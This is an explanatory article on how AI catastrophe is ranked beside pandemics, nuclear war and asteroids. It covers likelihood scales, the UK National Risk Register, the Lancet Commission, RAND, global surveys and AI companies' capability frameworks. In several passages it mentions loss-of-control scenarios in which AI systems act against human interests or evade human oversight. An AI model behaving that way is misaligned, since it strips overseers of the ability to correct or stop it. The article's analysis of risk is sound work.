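# Ranking AI catastrophe against pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids with qualitative likelihood scales

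## What does it mean to rank AI beside other catastrophes?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and gives two examples, pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems.

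Governments, international bodies and AI companies often state the chance of a disaster in words such as "very low" or ranges such as "less than 0.2%", and many then plot it on a chart of likelihood against severity. AI catastrophe is hard to place on such a chart because it has no past cases to count, its worst outcome is human extinction, and the technology behind it changes from year to year. Whether words and ranges misplace it relative to pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts depends first on what the ranking is meant to compare.

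Taken literally, the 2023 sentence compares priorities and gives no probabilities or death tolls. Yet the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the extinction risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. In *Fortune*, Bove (2023) wrote that the threat was "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed the statement, explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of extinction at all. He had signed because he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", as risks worth taking seriously without panic, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety has since added that word to the title of the statement's page, which is now *Statement on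 AI Extinction Risk*.

### Likelihood, severity and the grid

Safety engineers commonly split a risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this triplet, taken from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), to AI. It also distinguishes a hazard, the source of a risk, from a harm, the damage that results. Most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure what a model can do, which is only a hazard. A high score on a test of biological know-how doesn't show how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed or how many would die.

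Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within some period. Severity is how much harm it would do, measured in a unit such as money, deaths or years of healthy life. As a hypothetical example, a household faces three risks. A cracked phone screen has a 30% chance in any year and costs £150. A burst pipe has a 2% chance and costs £5,000. The third risk is a house fire, with a 0.15% chance of one that does £100,000 of damage and a 0.05% chance of one that destroys the whole house, worth £500,000.

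To get the expected loss, multiply the probability of each outcome by its harm and add up the results:

- phone: 0.30 × £150 = £45 a year
- pipe: 0.02 × £5,000 = £100 a year
- fire: (0.0015 × £100,000) + (0.0005 × £500,000) = £150 + £250 = £400 a year

More than half of the fire's expected loss comes from the rarer of its two outcomes.

Few households know numbers like these, but most people could say that a cracked screen is likely, a burst pipe possible and a fire unlikely. Such verbal expressions of chance are called probability words. If a household decides that "possible" means 1% to 10% a year, that range is a likelihood band, a set of probabilities treated as one category. A band can also be defined by numbers alone. If the household sorts the costs into severity bands as well, it can make a risk matrix, a grid that rates each hazard by its likelihood and severity bands.

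| | Minor (under £500) | Moderate (£500 to £10,000) | Severe (over £10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** (over 10% a year) | Medium: cracked screen | High | High |
| **Possible** (1% to 10% a year) | Low | Medium: burst pipe | High |
| **Unlikely** (under 1% a year) | Low | Low | Medium: house fire |

All three worries are rated medium, although the expected loss from fire is nearly nine times that from the phone. The ratings form an ordinal scale, so they show that high is worse than medium but not by how much. Numbering the columns 1 to 3 doesn't change this. The fire would score 3 for severity and the phone 1, but the average fire costs more than 1,300 times as much as a new screen.

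Touzet and colleagues call an assessment semi-quantitative when it puts numbers on categories in this way. Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on one grid. They accept that exact figures are not always feasible, and they describe the science of measuring AI as under-developed. Assessors may therefore be unable to justify anything more precise than a rough grid.

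Public warnings about AI often use probability words without giving a numerical range. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader could take "meaningful risk" as 1% and another as 30%. A headline such as Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) is even vaguer, since "may" is true of any chance above zero.

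Qualitative likelihood terms sometimes determine the ranking. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published an assessment of 17 threats to human health. It placed only malicious AI and nuclear conflict in its top tier, for threats that could cause extinction by 2100. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that these two have a "low" probability, while the commission discounted asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because theirs is "very low". The difference between "low" and "very low" therefore separated the threats at the top of the list from those left off it.

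### The event and the period

A likelihood means little unless the event is clearly defined. A "house fire" could be a pan flaring up on the stove or the loss of the building, and the first is far more common. Extinction is an especially high threshold. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Human efforts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fail. A global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity, is a lower threshold, which varies with the share each source chooses. Since every extinction is also a global catastrophe, the chance of a global catastrophe is at least as high as the chance of extinction. Comparing the chance of extinction from AI with the chance of another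 pandemic like COVID-19 therefore involves different thresholds as well as different hazards.

Each of the four hazards spans a range of events. A pandemic is a disease outbreak that spreads across much of the world, whether the pathogen came from nature or a laboratory. Nuclear war kills through explosions and fallout, and could kill many more through famine if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun and crops failed. An asteroid impact is the only one of the four that people play no part in causing. AI catastrophe covers both misuse, in which people do great harm using AI systems, and loss of control, in which the systems act against human interests and people cannot stop them.

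These categories overlap, so whoever ranks them has to decide what each one includes. The Lancet Commission's entry for AI covers malicious use, including the creation of new bioweapons, while its entry for pandemics covers only *naturally occurring* ones. A plague that terrorists designed with an AI model would therefore count towards AI. Counting it as a pandemic instead would move the deaths from one hazard to the other, with no change in the world. An entry for malicious use also leaves out loss of control, the danger that Christiano had in mind.

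The period needs fixing as well. Suppose that an event has the same chance p in every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. What remains is the chance that the event happens at least once:

p(n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The household's yearly chance of a fire is 0.2%. Over 25 years that becomes 1 − 0.998^25, or about 4.9%, and over 60 years about 11.3%. If the household kept the percentages on its grid but forgot the words "a year", the same fire would be unlikely over one year, possible over a 25-year mortgage and likely over a lifetime. (For small chances, n times p is close enough: 25 × 0.2% gives 5%.)

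The assumption that p is constant suits asteroids fairly well, because the number of large rocks that cross the Earth's path hardly changes within a century. It is a poor fit for AI, because the yearly risk might rise as systems become more capable, fall as people learn to control them, or be concentrated in a few dangerous years. If the chance differs from year to year, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance for that year if the catastrophe has not yet happened. Using this formula requires a judgement about the risk in every year of the period.

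Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction vary widely. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports the estimates that the Lancet Commission used, which came from a 2022 forecasting tournament. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions, put it at 0.4%. Anderson also cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and who in September 2026 gave a chance of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Anderson points out that this is over three times the specialists' figure for extinction by 2100.

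If the yearly chance is constant, the gap is far wider. Three per cent over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 0.04% a year, while 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, roughly 27 times as much. But if the specialists and Hubinger all expected the danger to fall within the same decade and then pass, the threefold gap would be the right one. We can't tell from the two percentages alone which comparison is fair. Other well-known figures are even harder to compare. Anderson also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. That figure comes with no time period and no definition of how bad the outcome must be, so it can't be ranked definitively against the others.

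### What the ranking is for

People who agree on the event, the period and the numbers may still rank the hazards differently because they use the ranking for different purposes. Some want to compare the size of the risks, usually by expected loss. Others want to judge how urgent it is to prepare, which depends on how much harm a delay would cause. Still others want to decide where additional money would do the most good.

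Fire is the household's biggest risk, with an expected loss of £400 a year. But if a hard frost is forecast for tonight, the pipe is the most urgent risk, because insulating it next month will be too late. Now suppose the house already has good smoke alarms, so another £20 alarm would cut the expected loss from fire by only £10 a year, while £20 of insulation would halve the expected loss from the pipe, saving £50. The next £20 should go on the pipe, even though fire is four times as big a risk.

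Much of the argument around the 2023 statement concerned urgency. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its press release that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19 and that it was "not too early" to build institutions for AI. That could be right even if AI were the smallest of the four risks, because institutions take years to set up. Schneier thought the timing supported the opposite conclusion. He agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who held that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. On that premise, serious harms closer at hand deserve more weight. The disagreement depends on when runaway AI might arrive, and Christiano's "very near term", three years later, contradicts the premise that it is some way off.

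Schneier also remarked that the world could surely spend the same effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, and called that "a really low bar". This is a claim about spending, and it doesn't follow from the two risks being similar in size. Equal spending makes sense if an extra pound buys about as much safety in one field as in the other, which needs separate evidence.

The Lancet Commission came closer to ranking threats by how much harm action could prevent. It measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs. Anderson explains that the commission modelled a best and a worst plausible future up to 2100 for each threat and treated the gap between them as the loss that policy could still prevent. The gap is about 23 billion DALYs for obesity. It is about 10.4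 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict, according to *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Obesity therefore ranks above both by preventable DALYs, but the commission's tiers place both above obesity because, unlike obesity, they could cause human extinction.

The Chinese headline gives yet another ranking. It translates roughly as "*The Lancet* warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity", but the article compares amounts of lost health, which by themselves don't show how likely anything is. The figure of 10.4 billion DALYs also can't be the toll of extinction in the near future, because eight billion people who each lost forty healthy years would lose 320 billion. Estimates of preventable loss also leave out the cost of prevention. A finance ministry with another billion to spend would need to know how much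 of the 23 billion or the 10.4 billion DALYs that money could prevent.

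## How do governments and international bodies rank AI?

Since 2008 the British government has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified document called the National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It covers 95 risks, from terrorist attacks to heatwaves, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026). The government department or agency responsible for each risk writes a scenario, estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and defends those estimates to a panel of experts. Emergency planners use the results, so a hazard's rating, or its absence from the register, can affect what councils, hospitals and water companies prepare for.

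### The British scales

Officials score likelihood by estimating the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents, diseases and bad weather, and two years for attacks because hostile plans can change quickly. For attacks, analysts also weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. Officials then place the percentage in one of five likelihood bands. They also score severity from 1 to 5.

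| Score | Chance in the period | Matching probability word | Severity | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | "unlikely" up to "almost certain" | Catastrophic | over 1,000 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | "highly unlikely" | Significant | 201 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | "remote chance" | Moderate | 41 to 200 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | "remote chance" | Limited | 9 to 40 |
| 1 | under 0.2% | "remote chance" | Minor | 1 to 8 |

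The percentages, periods and severity names come from the 2026 guide. The death tolls and probability words come from the previous edition, *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (UK government, 2025). The death tolls appear not to have changed. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Infosecurity Magazine) gives a toll of up to 200 deaths for "moderate" entries that are new in 2026, which matches the upper limit of the third band in 2025.

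The probability words come from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, and they fit the register badly. "Remote chance" covers three bands. The 5% to 25% band is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick, but the UK government's 2026 guide labels it "High" for a pandemic. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local emergency-planning partnership, also calls the band "high", on a scale from "very low" to "very high". A "highly unlikely" cyber attack and a "high" likelihood pandemic can therefore have the same score. "High" makes sense only relative to the other risks on the register, nearly all of which are improbable.

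The two periods can also mislead anyone comparing risks across the grid. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. The difference in periods alone can make the yearly likelihoods of an attack and an accident in the same square differ by a factor of two and a half.

Both scales are logarithmic, with each boundary between bands of likelihood or deaths five times the one below it. The severity score combines deaths with effects on essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations, so a risk can reach the top band mainly by disrupting daily life. In 2026 officials moved the loss of drinking water up to "catastrophic" after finding that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (BCI, 2026), from an institute for business continuity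 managers, lists loss of drinking water and a pandemic as the two most severe risks on the register.

The top band has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people in the UK would score 5 for deaths, as would one that killed the entire population of roughly 69 million. If the scale kept rising by factors of five, it would need seven bands, rather than one, to cover the range from 1,000 deaths to the whole population.

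### The reasonable worst case

Officials score each hazard on a single reasonable worst-case scenario rather than the full range of outcomes. According to an account of the method released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario must be challenging yet plausible and rest on suitable evidence, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. This rule is meant to keep comparisons fair, since planners might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

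It also changes what the percentage means. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (UKHSA, 2026), which looks five years ahead. The agency put the chance of a pandemic caused by influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, as Le Net (2026) reported in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. A month later the National Risk Register put the chance of a pandemic at 5% to 25%, also over five years. These figures can both be right, because the register's scenario is a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population develops symptoms, and many pandemics would be milder. Reading 5% to 25% as the chance of any pandemic would therefore underestimate it.

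The word "reasonable" creates a problem for AI, because officials set aside "highly unlikely extremes" before choosing the worst plausible version of a risk. In the household example, more than half of the expected loss from fire came from the rarer and worse of its two outcomes, which a rule like this could have excluded. Most of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns an extreme outcome with no precedent. A department that followed the rule faithfully might well base its AI scenario on something much smaller, score that accurately, and leave human extinction out of the assessment.

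### Pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids on the grid

The pandemic entry has the top severity score and the second-highest likelihood score, which puts it among the worst risks on the register. The accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory has a separate entry. In 2025 that entry had the lowest likelihood score and only "limited" severity, a band that stops at 40 deaths, so its scenario must be far smaller than a pandemic. Deaths from a pandemic that began with a laboratory accident would belong under the pandemic entry.

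The register's entry on nuclear war covers only "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". The 2026 matrix gives it a likelihood of 1% to 5% and a severity of "significant", each one step below a pandemic. Officials score mainly the effects inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad, which helps explain the low severity score. A nuclear exchange between two distant countries could kill millions of people there and still count as "significant". The public register has no entry for a nuclear attack on Britain, and the UK government acknowledges that it does not publish or list some highly sensitive risks individually.

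Other entries cover accidents at nuclear power stations, radiation from sites overseas, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. In the 2025 edition, a civil nuclear accident had the same severity score as a pandemic but a lower likelihood. None of the nuclear ratings is for nuclear war, the risk named in the 2023 statement on AI.

The 2025 edition listed 89 risks, but asteroid impact was not among them. The only risk from space was severe space weather, meaning solar storms that damage power grids and satellites. None of the additions that the government described in July 2026 is an asteroid impact either. Asteroids are probably missing because the chance of a devastating impact within five years is far below 0.2%. But the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, just as the highest severity band has no upper limit, so if officials did include asteroids,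 they would give them the same likelihood score as a risk thousands of times more probable.

### AI as a chronic risk

AI catastrophe does not appear on the grid. The government separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which are long-running challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. It classes floods and terrorist attacks as acute, and climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI as chronic. The register last included chronic risks in 2020, and officials now assess them through a different process. In the 2025 edition, the government gave two examples of what AI might do, both mild by the standards of this debate: more misinformation, and weaker economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly.

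The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, produced through a separate process, covers 26 risks without giving any of them a probability. The government says the usual scoring is less effective for chronic risks because they are "systemic and enduring". Analysts gather evidence on the present situation, hold workshops on how it could develop, and map which risks would worsen which others.

This is a good argument for climate change, which is already happening, so there is no point in estimating its likelihood over the next five years. The same is true of some effects of AI, such as gradual changes in the kinds of work people do. The argument is much less convincing for an AI system that escapes its operators' control, or for a terrorist who releases a virus designed with a model's help. Those would be sudden events requiring an emergency response, which is how the government defines an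 acute risk. AI poses both kinds of risk, but the government puts them all in one category.

The analysis also advises businesses that want to run their own workshops. It warns that participants tend to dwell on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and suggests steering the discussion back when it drifts to either extreme. Elsewhere it tells participants not to limit themselves to what seems likely. Both pieces of advice are sensible for a firm thinking about its staff and suppliers. But when a hazard's worst outcome is extinction, steering discussion away from dystopian views could easily exclude the outcome that matters most.

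Loss of control does appear in a different government register. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise to include them. He pointed to AI's status as a chronic risk and said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which contains loss-of-control scenarios. The government had therefore already treated loss of control as a risk it could describe in scenarios, but the public had no rating to compare with those for pandemics and floods. In April four MPs wrote to ask for the analysis behind the management of several chronic technology risks, including AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

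### What changed in 2026

The July 2026 edition left AI in the chronic category. According to *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government added seven risks, including cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, and linked these to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Another addition, "digital resilience failure", covers mass IT outages like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the cyber attacks on data centres and water systems are rated 5% to 25% likely and "moderate" in severity, while digital outage scenarios range from 1% to over 25% in likelihood and from "moderate" to "catastrophic" in severity.

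AI thus enters the grid as a cause of other hazards. The 2026 guide requires the owner of an acute risk to show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it and make it worse. This is better than ignoring the connection, because if AI makes it easier to break into a water company's control systems, the score for that attack can go up. But the method spreads AI's contribution across dozens of entries, and nobody can recover the total from the published scores. It also misses dangers that have no entry, such as an AI system acting against human interests on its own initiative.

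On 12 October 2026 the government went further in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). It said it would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, and it named loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", as one of them. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Ministers also want a way to identify and report near misses. The government said it was worried that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle.

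These preparations treat AI as an acute risk, although the government does not formally call it one. They deal with law and emergency response, and AI's formal classification remains as it was in July. That classification now looks out of date by the government's own reasoning, although a likelihood score would be hard to assign.

Converting the three estimates of extinction risk from the previous section to the register's five-year period shows how hard this would be. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the AI specialists' 3% by 2100 becomes about 0.195%, just inside the lowest band, and the superforecasters' 0.4% becomes about 0.03%, well inside it. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade becomes at least 5.1%, which falls in the second-highest band, the same as a catastrophic pandemic. The choice between respectable sources could therefore shift AI by three bands, where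 the largest possible shift is four. If officials classed the scenario as a malicious attack, they would use the two-year period instead, and Hubinger's 10% would become 2.1%, one band lower.

The register's top severity band also starts far below extinction, at more than 1,000 deaths in the UK. An AI disaster that reaches this band is at least as likely as extinction, so a reasonable worst-case scenario for AI would belong in the likelihood band these figures suggest or in a higher one. How much higher depends on the scenario, and the government has not published one.

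### Earlier criticism and the government's replies

Most of these weaknesses were familiar before AI became a public worry. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning criticised the government's national risk assessment as too secretive and considered its horizon, then two years, too short. The committee also thought that ranking hazards by likelihood and impact gave too little weight to rare but ruinous events, and it wanted officials to consider the country's vulnerability as well.

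The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method at the government's request and published the lessons in *Building Resilience* (2023). The Academy favoured several scenarios for each hazard over a single reasonable worst case, longer time horizons for hazards that needed them, and more attention to how one failure sets off another. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, had made similar arguments in *Future Proof* (2021). *Future Proof* singled out AI and engineered pandemics as dangers the state was neglecting and called for a chief risk officer in government.

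COVID-19 gave some support to the engineers' point about scenarios. Planners who rely on a single scenario assume that the real event will resemble it. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario described an illness like influenza. According to the UK government's 2025 edition, planners assumed that preparations for flu would largely work for any other disease that spreads through the air.

The government accepted much of this. By the 2023 edition it had extended the period for non-malicious risks from two years to five, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* records. It now writes additional scenarios where the effects or the necessary planning would differ substantially. It published more of the assessment, set up the separate process for chronic risks, and created a Head of Resilience, though not the chief risk officer the think tank wanted. It kept the matrix and the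 two-year period for attacks.

The outcome for AI was mixed. A five-year horizon is better than a two-year one, but it is still short for a technology whose worst risks many people expect later than that. The chronic process was supposed to give slow-moving dangers the attention that an emergency register couldn't, but it has become the reason AI has no score. Critics had asked for rare and ruinous events to count for more, but officials took AI off the chart that compares such events.

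### Global assessments

The Lancet Commission's ranking differs greatly from the British one. Its top tier contains two threats: malicious AI, and nuclear conflict with the famine that would follow. The British grid omits malicious AI and includes nuclear conflict only as a miscalculation between other countries. The commission also ranked obesity, though lower, while the British register would exclude it because it is not an emergency.

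Since the commission discounted asteroids and supervolcanoes for their low probability, AI could rank at the top only if it was likely enough not to be discounted too. The commission took its evidence for that likelihood from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which ended before ChatGPT was released. The forecasts were four years old when the commission published, which is a very long time in AI. They also estimated the chance of extinction from AI of any kind, whereas the commission's entry is for *malicious* AI, so some of the probability belongs to loss of control and should have been counted elsewhere. If the danger has grown since 2022, the forecasts are too low, but if much of it comes from loss of control, they are too high for this entry.

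The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Secretary of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the assessment at RAND, an American research organisation. Congress chose the six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, sudden and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* quotes the definition used for all six, which describes a global catastrophic risk as one "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. This threshold is lower and vaguer than extinction, since it specifies no death toll.

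RAND could estimate how often asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions occur from craters, telescope observations and old ash deposits. It gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, but described how AI could do harm, including by making nuclear war or pandemics more likely and by leaving people with less control over the institutions they depend on. Omitting a number was faithful to the evidence, but it left the comparison Congress had asked for incomplete. The Lancet Commission dismissed asteroids and supervolcanoes, the best-measured hazards on RAND's list, as negligible and placed AI among its top two.

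RAND and the commission also separated the hazards differently. The American definition of a severe pandemic includes diseases from synthetic biology as well as natural ones, so it covers an engineered plague that the commission would count towards AI.

The choice of risks depends heavily on who draws up the list. A third list, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026), covers five risks without ranking them: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Asteroids appear again, pandemics have no heading of their own, and AI is included only in its military use.

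### Surveys of concern

The two best-known recurring rankings of world risks are opinion surveys. For its *Global Risk Report*, published in September 2026, the United Nations surveyed about 1,300 people from governments, business, civil society and the UN system in 155 countries. They judged 28 risks for likelihood, severity, urgency and how well prepared international institutions were, as 尚 (2026) explains in *联合国报告：大规模战争在全球风险排名中迅速攀升*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Respondents ranked failure to act on climate change as the most important risk. Large-scale war rose 16 places from the first survey, in 2024. Concern about AI and other frontier technologies, including the risk that they concentrate power, rose sharply.

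The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveyed more than 1,300 experts for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026). The report covers 2026, the period to 2028 and the period to 2036, and ranks risks by severity for the two longer periods. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise between the two lists, according to a digest by Atelier Horizons. The four risks above it in the ten-year list are extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation, which AI can also produce.

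The British register looks two or five years ahead, so its time frame is much closer to that of the list on which AI came 30th. Extending the period to ten years could change AI's rank considerably, even if people's beliefs about the technology stayed the same.

| Ranking | Who judged | What they judged | Where AI came |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register (UK government) | Departments, with expert challenge | Chance and harm of one scenario, over two or five years | Chronic risk, not scored |
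| Lancet Commission | The commission, with forecasts from 2022 | Health loss and potential for extinction, to 2100 | Top tier (malicious AI), with nuclear conflict |
| RAND (Willis and colleagues) | A research team | Risk to civilisation from six hazards chosen by Congress | No probability |
| *Global Risk Report* (United Nations) | About 1,300 people in 155 countries | Likelihood, severity, urgency and preparedness for 28 risks | Rose sharply from 2024 |
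| *Global Risks Report* (World Economic Forum) | Over 1,300 experts | Severity, over two and ten years | 30th, then fifth |

A survey rank can't be read as a probability, because it averages the answers of people who may have understood the question differently. "Adverse outcomes" is broad enough to include lost jobs and faulty medical advice, so a respondent who rated its severity high may not have been thinking of mass death. Another may have rated it low because catastrophe seemed improbable, even though the form asked about severity.

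A survey percentage usually shows how many respondents hold a view, not how probable they think an event is. In the UN survey, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year. If "expect" means giving it a chance of more than half, the average probability across all respondents could be anywhere from about 18% to about 68%. It would be about 18% (0.36 × 50%) if those 36% were all barely over half and everyone else thought war impossible. It would be about 68% (36% + 0.64 × 50%) if the 36% were certain and everyone else was just short of half.

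These surveys measure attention well, but attention changes for reasons other than risk. In the Forum's two-year outlook, every environmental risk lost severity points as short-term worries took over, according to *Global Risks Report 2026* (Scoop, 2026), although nothing suggests that the climate had become safer. Pandemics are a clearer example. In the UN survey, new pandemics and other biological risks lost more perceived importance than any other risk, which the United Nations links to the six years since COVID-19. Three months before the UN published that result, the UKHSA put the chance of another influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years at more than one in four.

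## How do AI companies state the chance of catastrophe?

AI companies have evidence that governments and survey respondents lack, because they can test a model before anyone else sees it. Several of them publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the company watches for and what it will do when a test finds one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) began in September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the chip maker NVIDIA have published frameworks too. Most of these frameworks rate what a model can do but don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. In its risk reports, Anthropic also describes in words the risk of catastrophe from its own models.

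### Capability levels

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each field has two levels. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. In biology, for example, a model is High if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

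OpenAI gives numbers for severity but not for likelihood. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is roughly where the top band of the British register begins.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Several definitions depend on whether the model would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends partly on likelihood, but Google DeepMind gives no probability.

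Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts with scenarios in which someone causes a catastrophe with a cyber attack or a chemical or biological weapon, then rates a model by how much it would help. A model is "Moderate" if it gives no significant help, "High" if it helps significantly but not enough to carry out the scenario, and "Critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry it out. Meta calls these risk thresholds, but they measure how much a model would help someone who is already trying to cause a catastrophe, and leave out how many such people there are.

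A "High" rating can therefore lead to opposite decisions. OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards are in place, while Meta, under its 2025 framework, holds a High model back until it has reduced the risk to Moderate. In the British guide, "High" is a band of likelihood, not a level of capability.

### From a capability level to a yearly probability

Asteroid risk is stated as the chance that a specific event, such as an object over a certain size hitting the Earth, will happen in a given year. "High" and "Critical" describe a model on the day of the test, so to convert them into a yearly probability of disaster, an analyst has to make assumptions about everything that happens between a capable model and a disaster.

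Suppose that a model is High in biology, and that the event is an attack with its help that kills at least a million people. The figures here are invented:

- chance that someone with the intent gets past the safeguards in a given year: 5%
- chance that this person then makes and releases a working pathogen: 2%
- chance that the release kills a million people: 10%

Multiplying these three figures gives 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 0.01% a year. But nobody knows the figures well. If each is three times higher, the result is 0.27% a year, and if each is three times lower, it is about 0.0004%. The model is rated High in both cases, although the results differ by a factor of more than 700.

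Unlike an asteroid estimate, a model's capability level can also stay the same while the risk changes. Better safeguards would lower the risk, and a leak of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would raise it, but neither would change what the model can do. A model rated High with strong safeguards may well be safer than a slightly less capable one with none.

### NVIDIA's score of 1 to 64

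NVIDIA, which releases AI models as well as chips, comes closer to a traditional risk matrix. Its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying ordinal ratings. Three ratings of 1 to 4 would produce that range but only 16 different scores, because many combinations have the same product, so such a scale is much coarser than its maximum suggests.

Multiplying the ratings also requires an assumption about what they mean. An assessor might rate two invented hazards on how often the harm happens, how long it lasts and how hard it is to detect.

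| Hazard | Frequency | Duration | Detection | Score | Average days of harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI scheduling closes a clinic | 4 (ten times a year) | 2 (one day) | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| AI-assisted sabotage poisons a reservoir | 2 (once a decade) | 4 (ten years) | 2 | 16 | 365 |

The scores are equal, but the poisoned reservoir causes more than 36 times as many days of harm. Multiplying the ratings treats a 4 as twice a 2, but on this assessor's scales a frequency rated 4 is a hundred times one rated 2, and a duration rated 4 is 3,650 times one rated 2. If the clinic's failures were a little harder to notice, its detection rating might rise to 3 and its score to 24, above the reservoir's.

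The calculation would be sound if each rating were proportional to what it measures, so that a harm rated 4 for frequency happened four times as often as one rated 1. But four such ratings cover only a fourfold range of frequency, and the hazards range from daily faults to events nobody has ever seen. A company can still use the score to decide which of its own products to examine first, though nobody can convert it into a probability.

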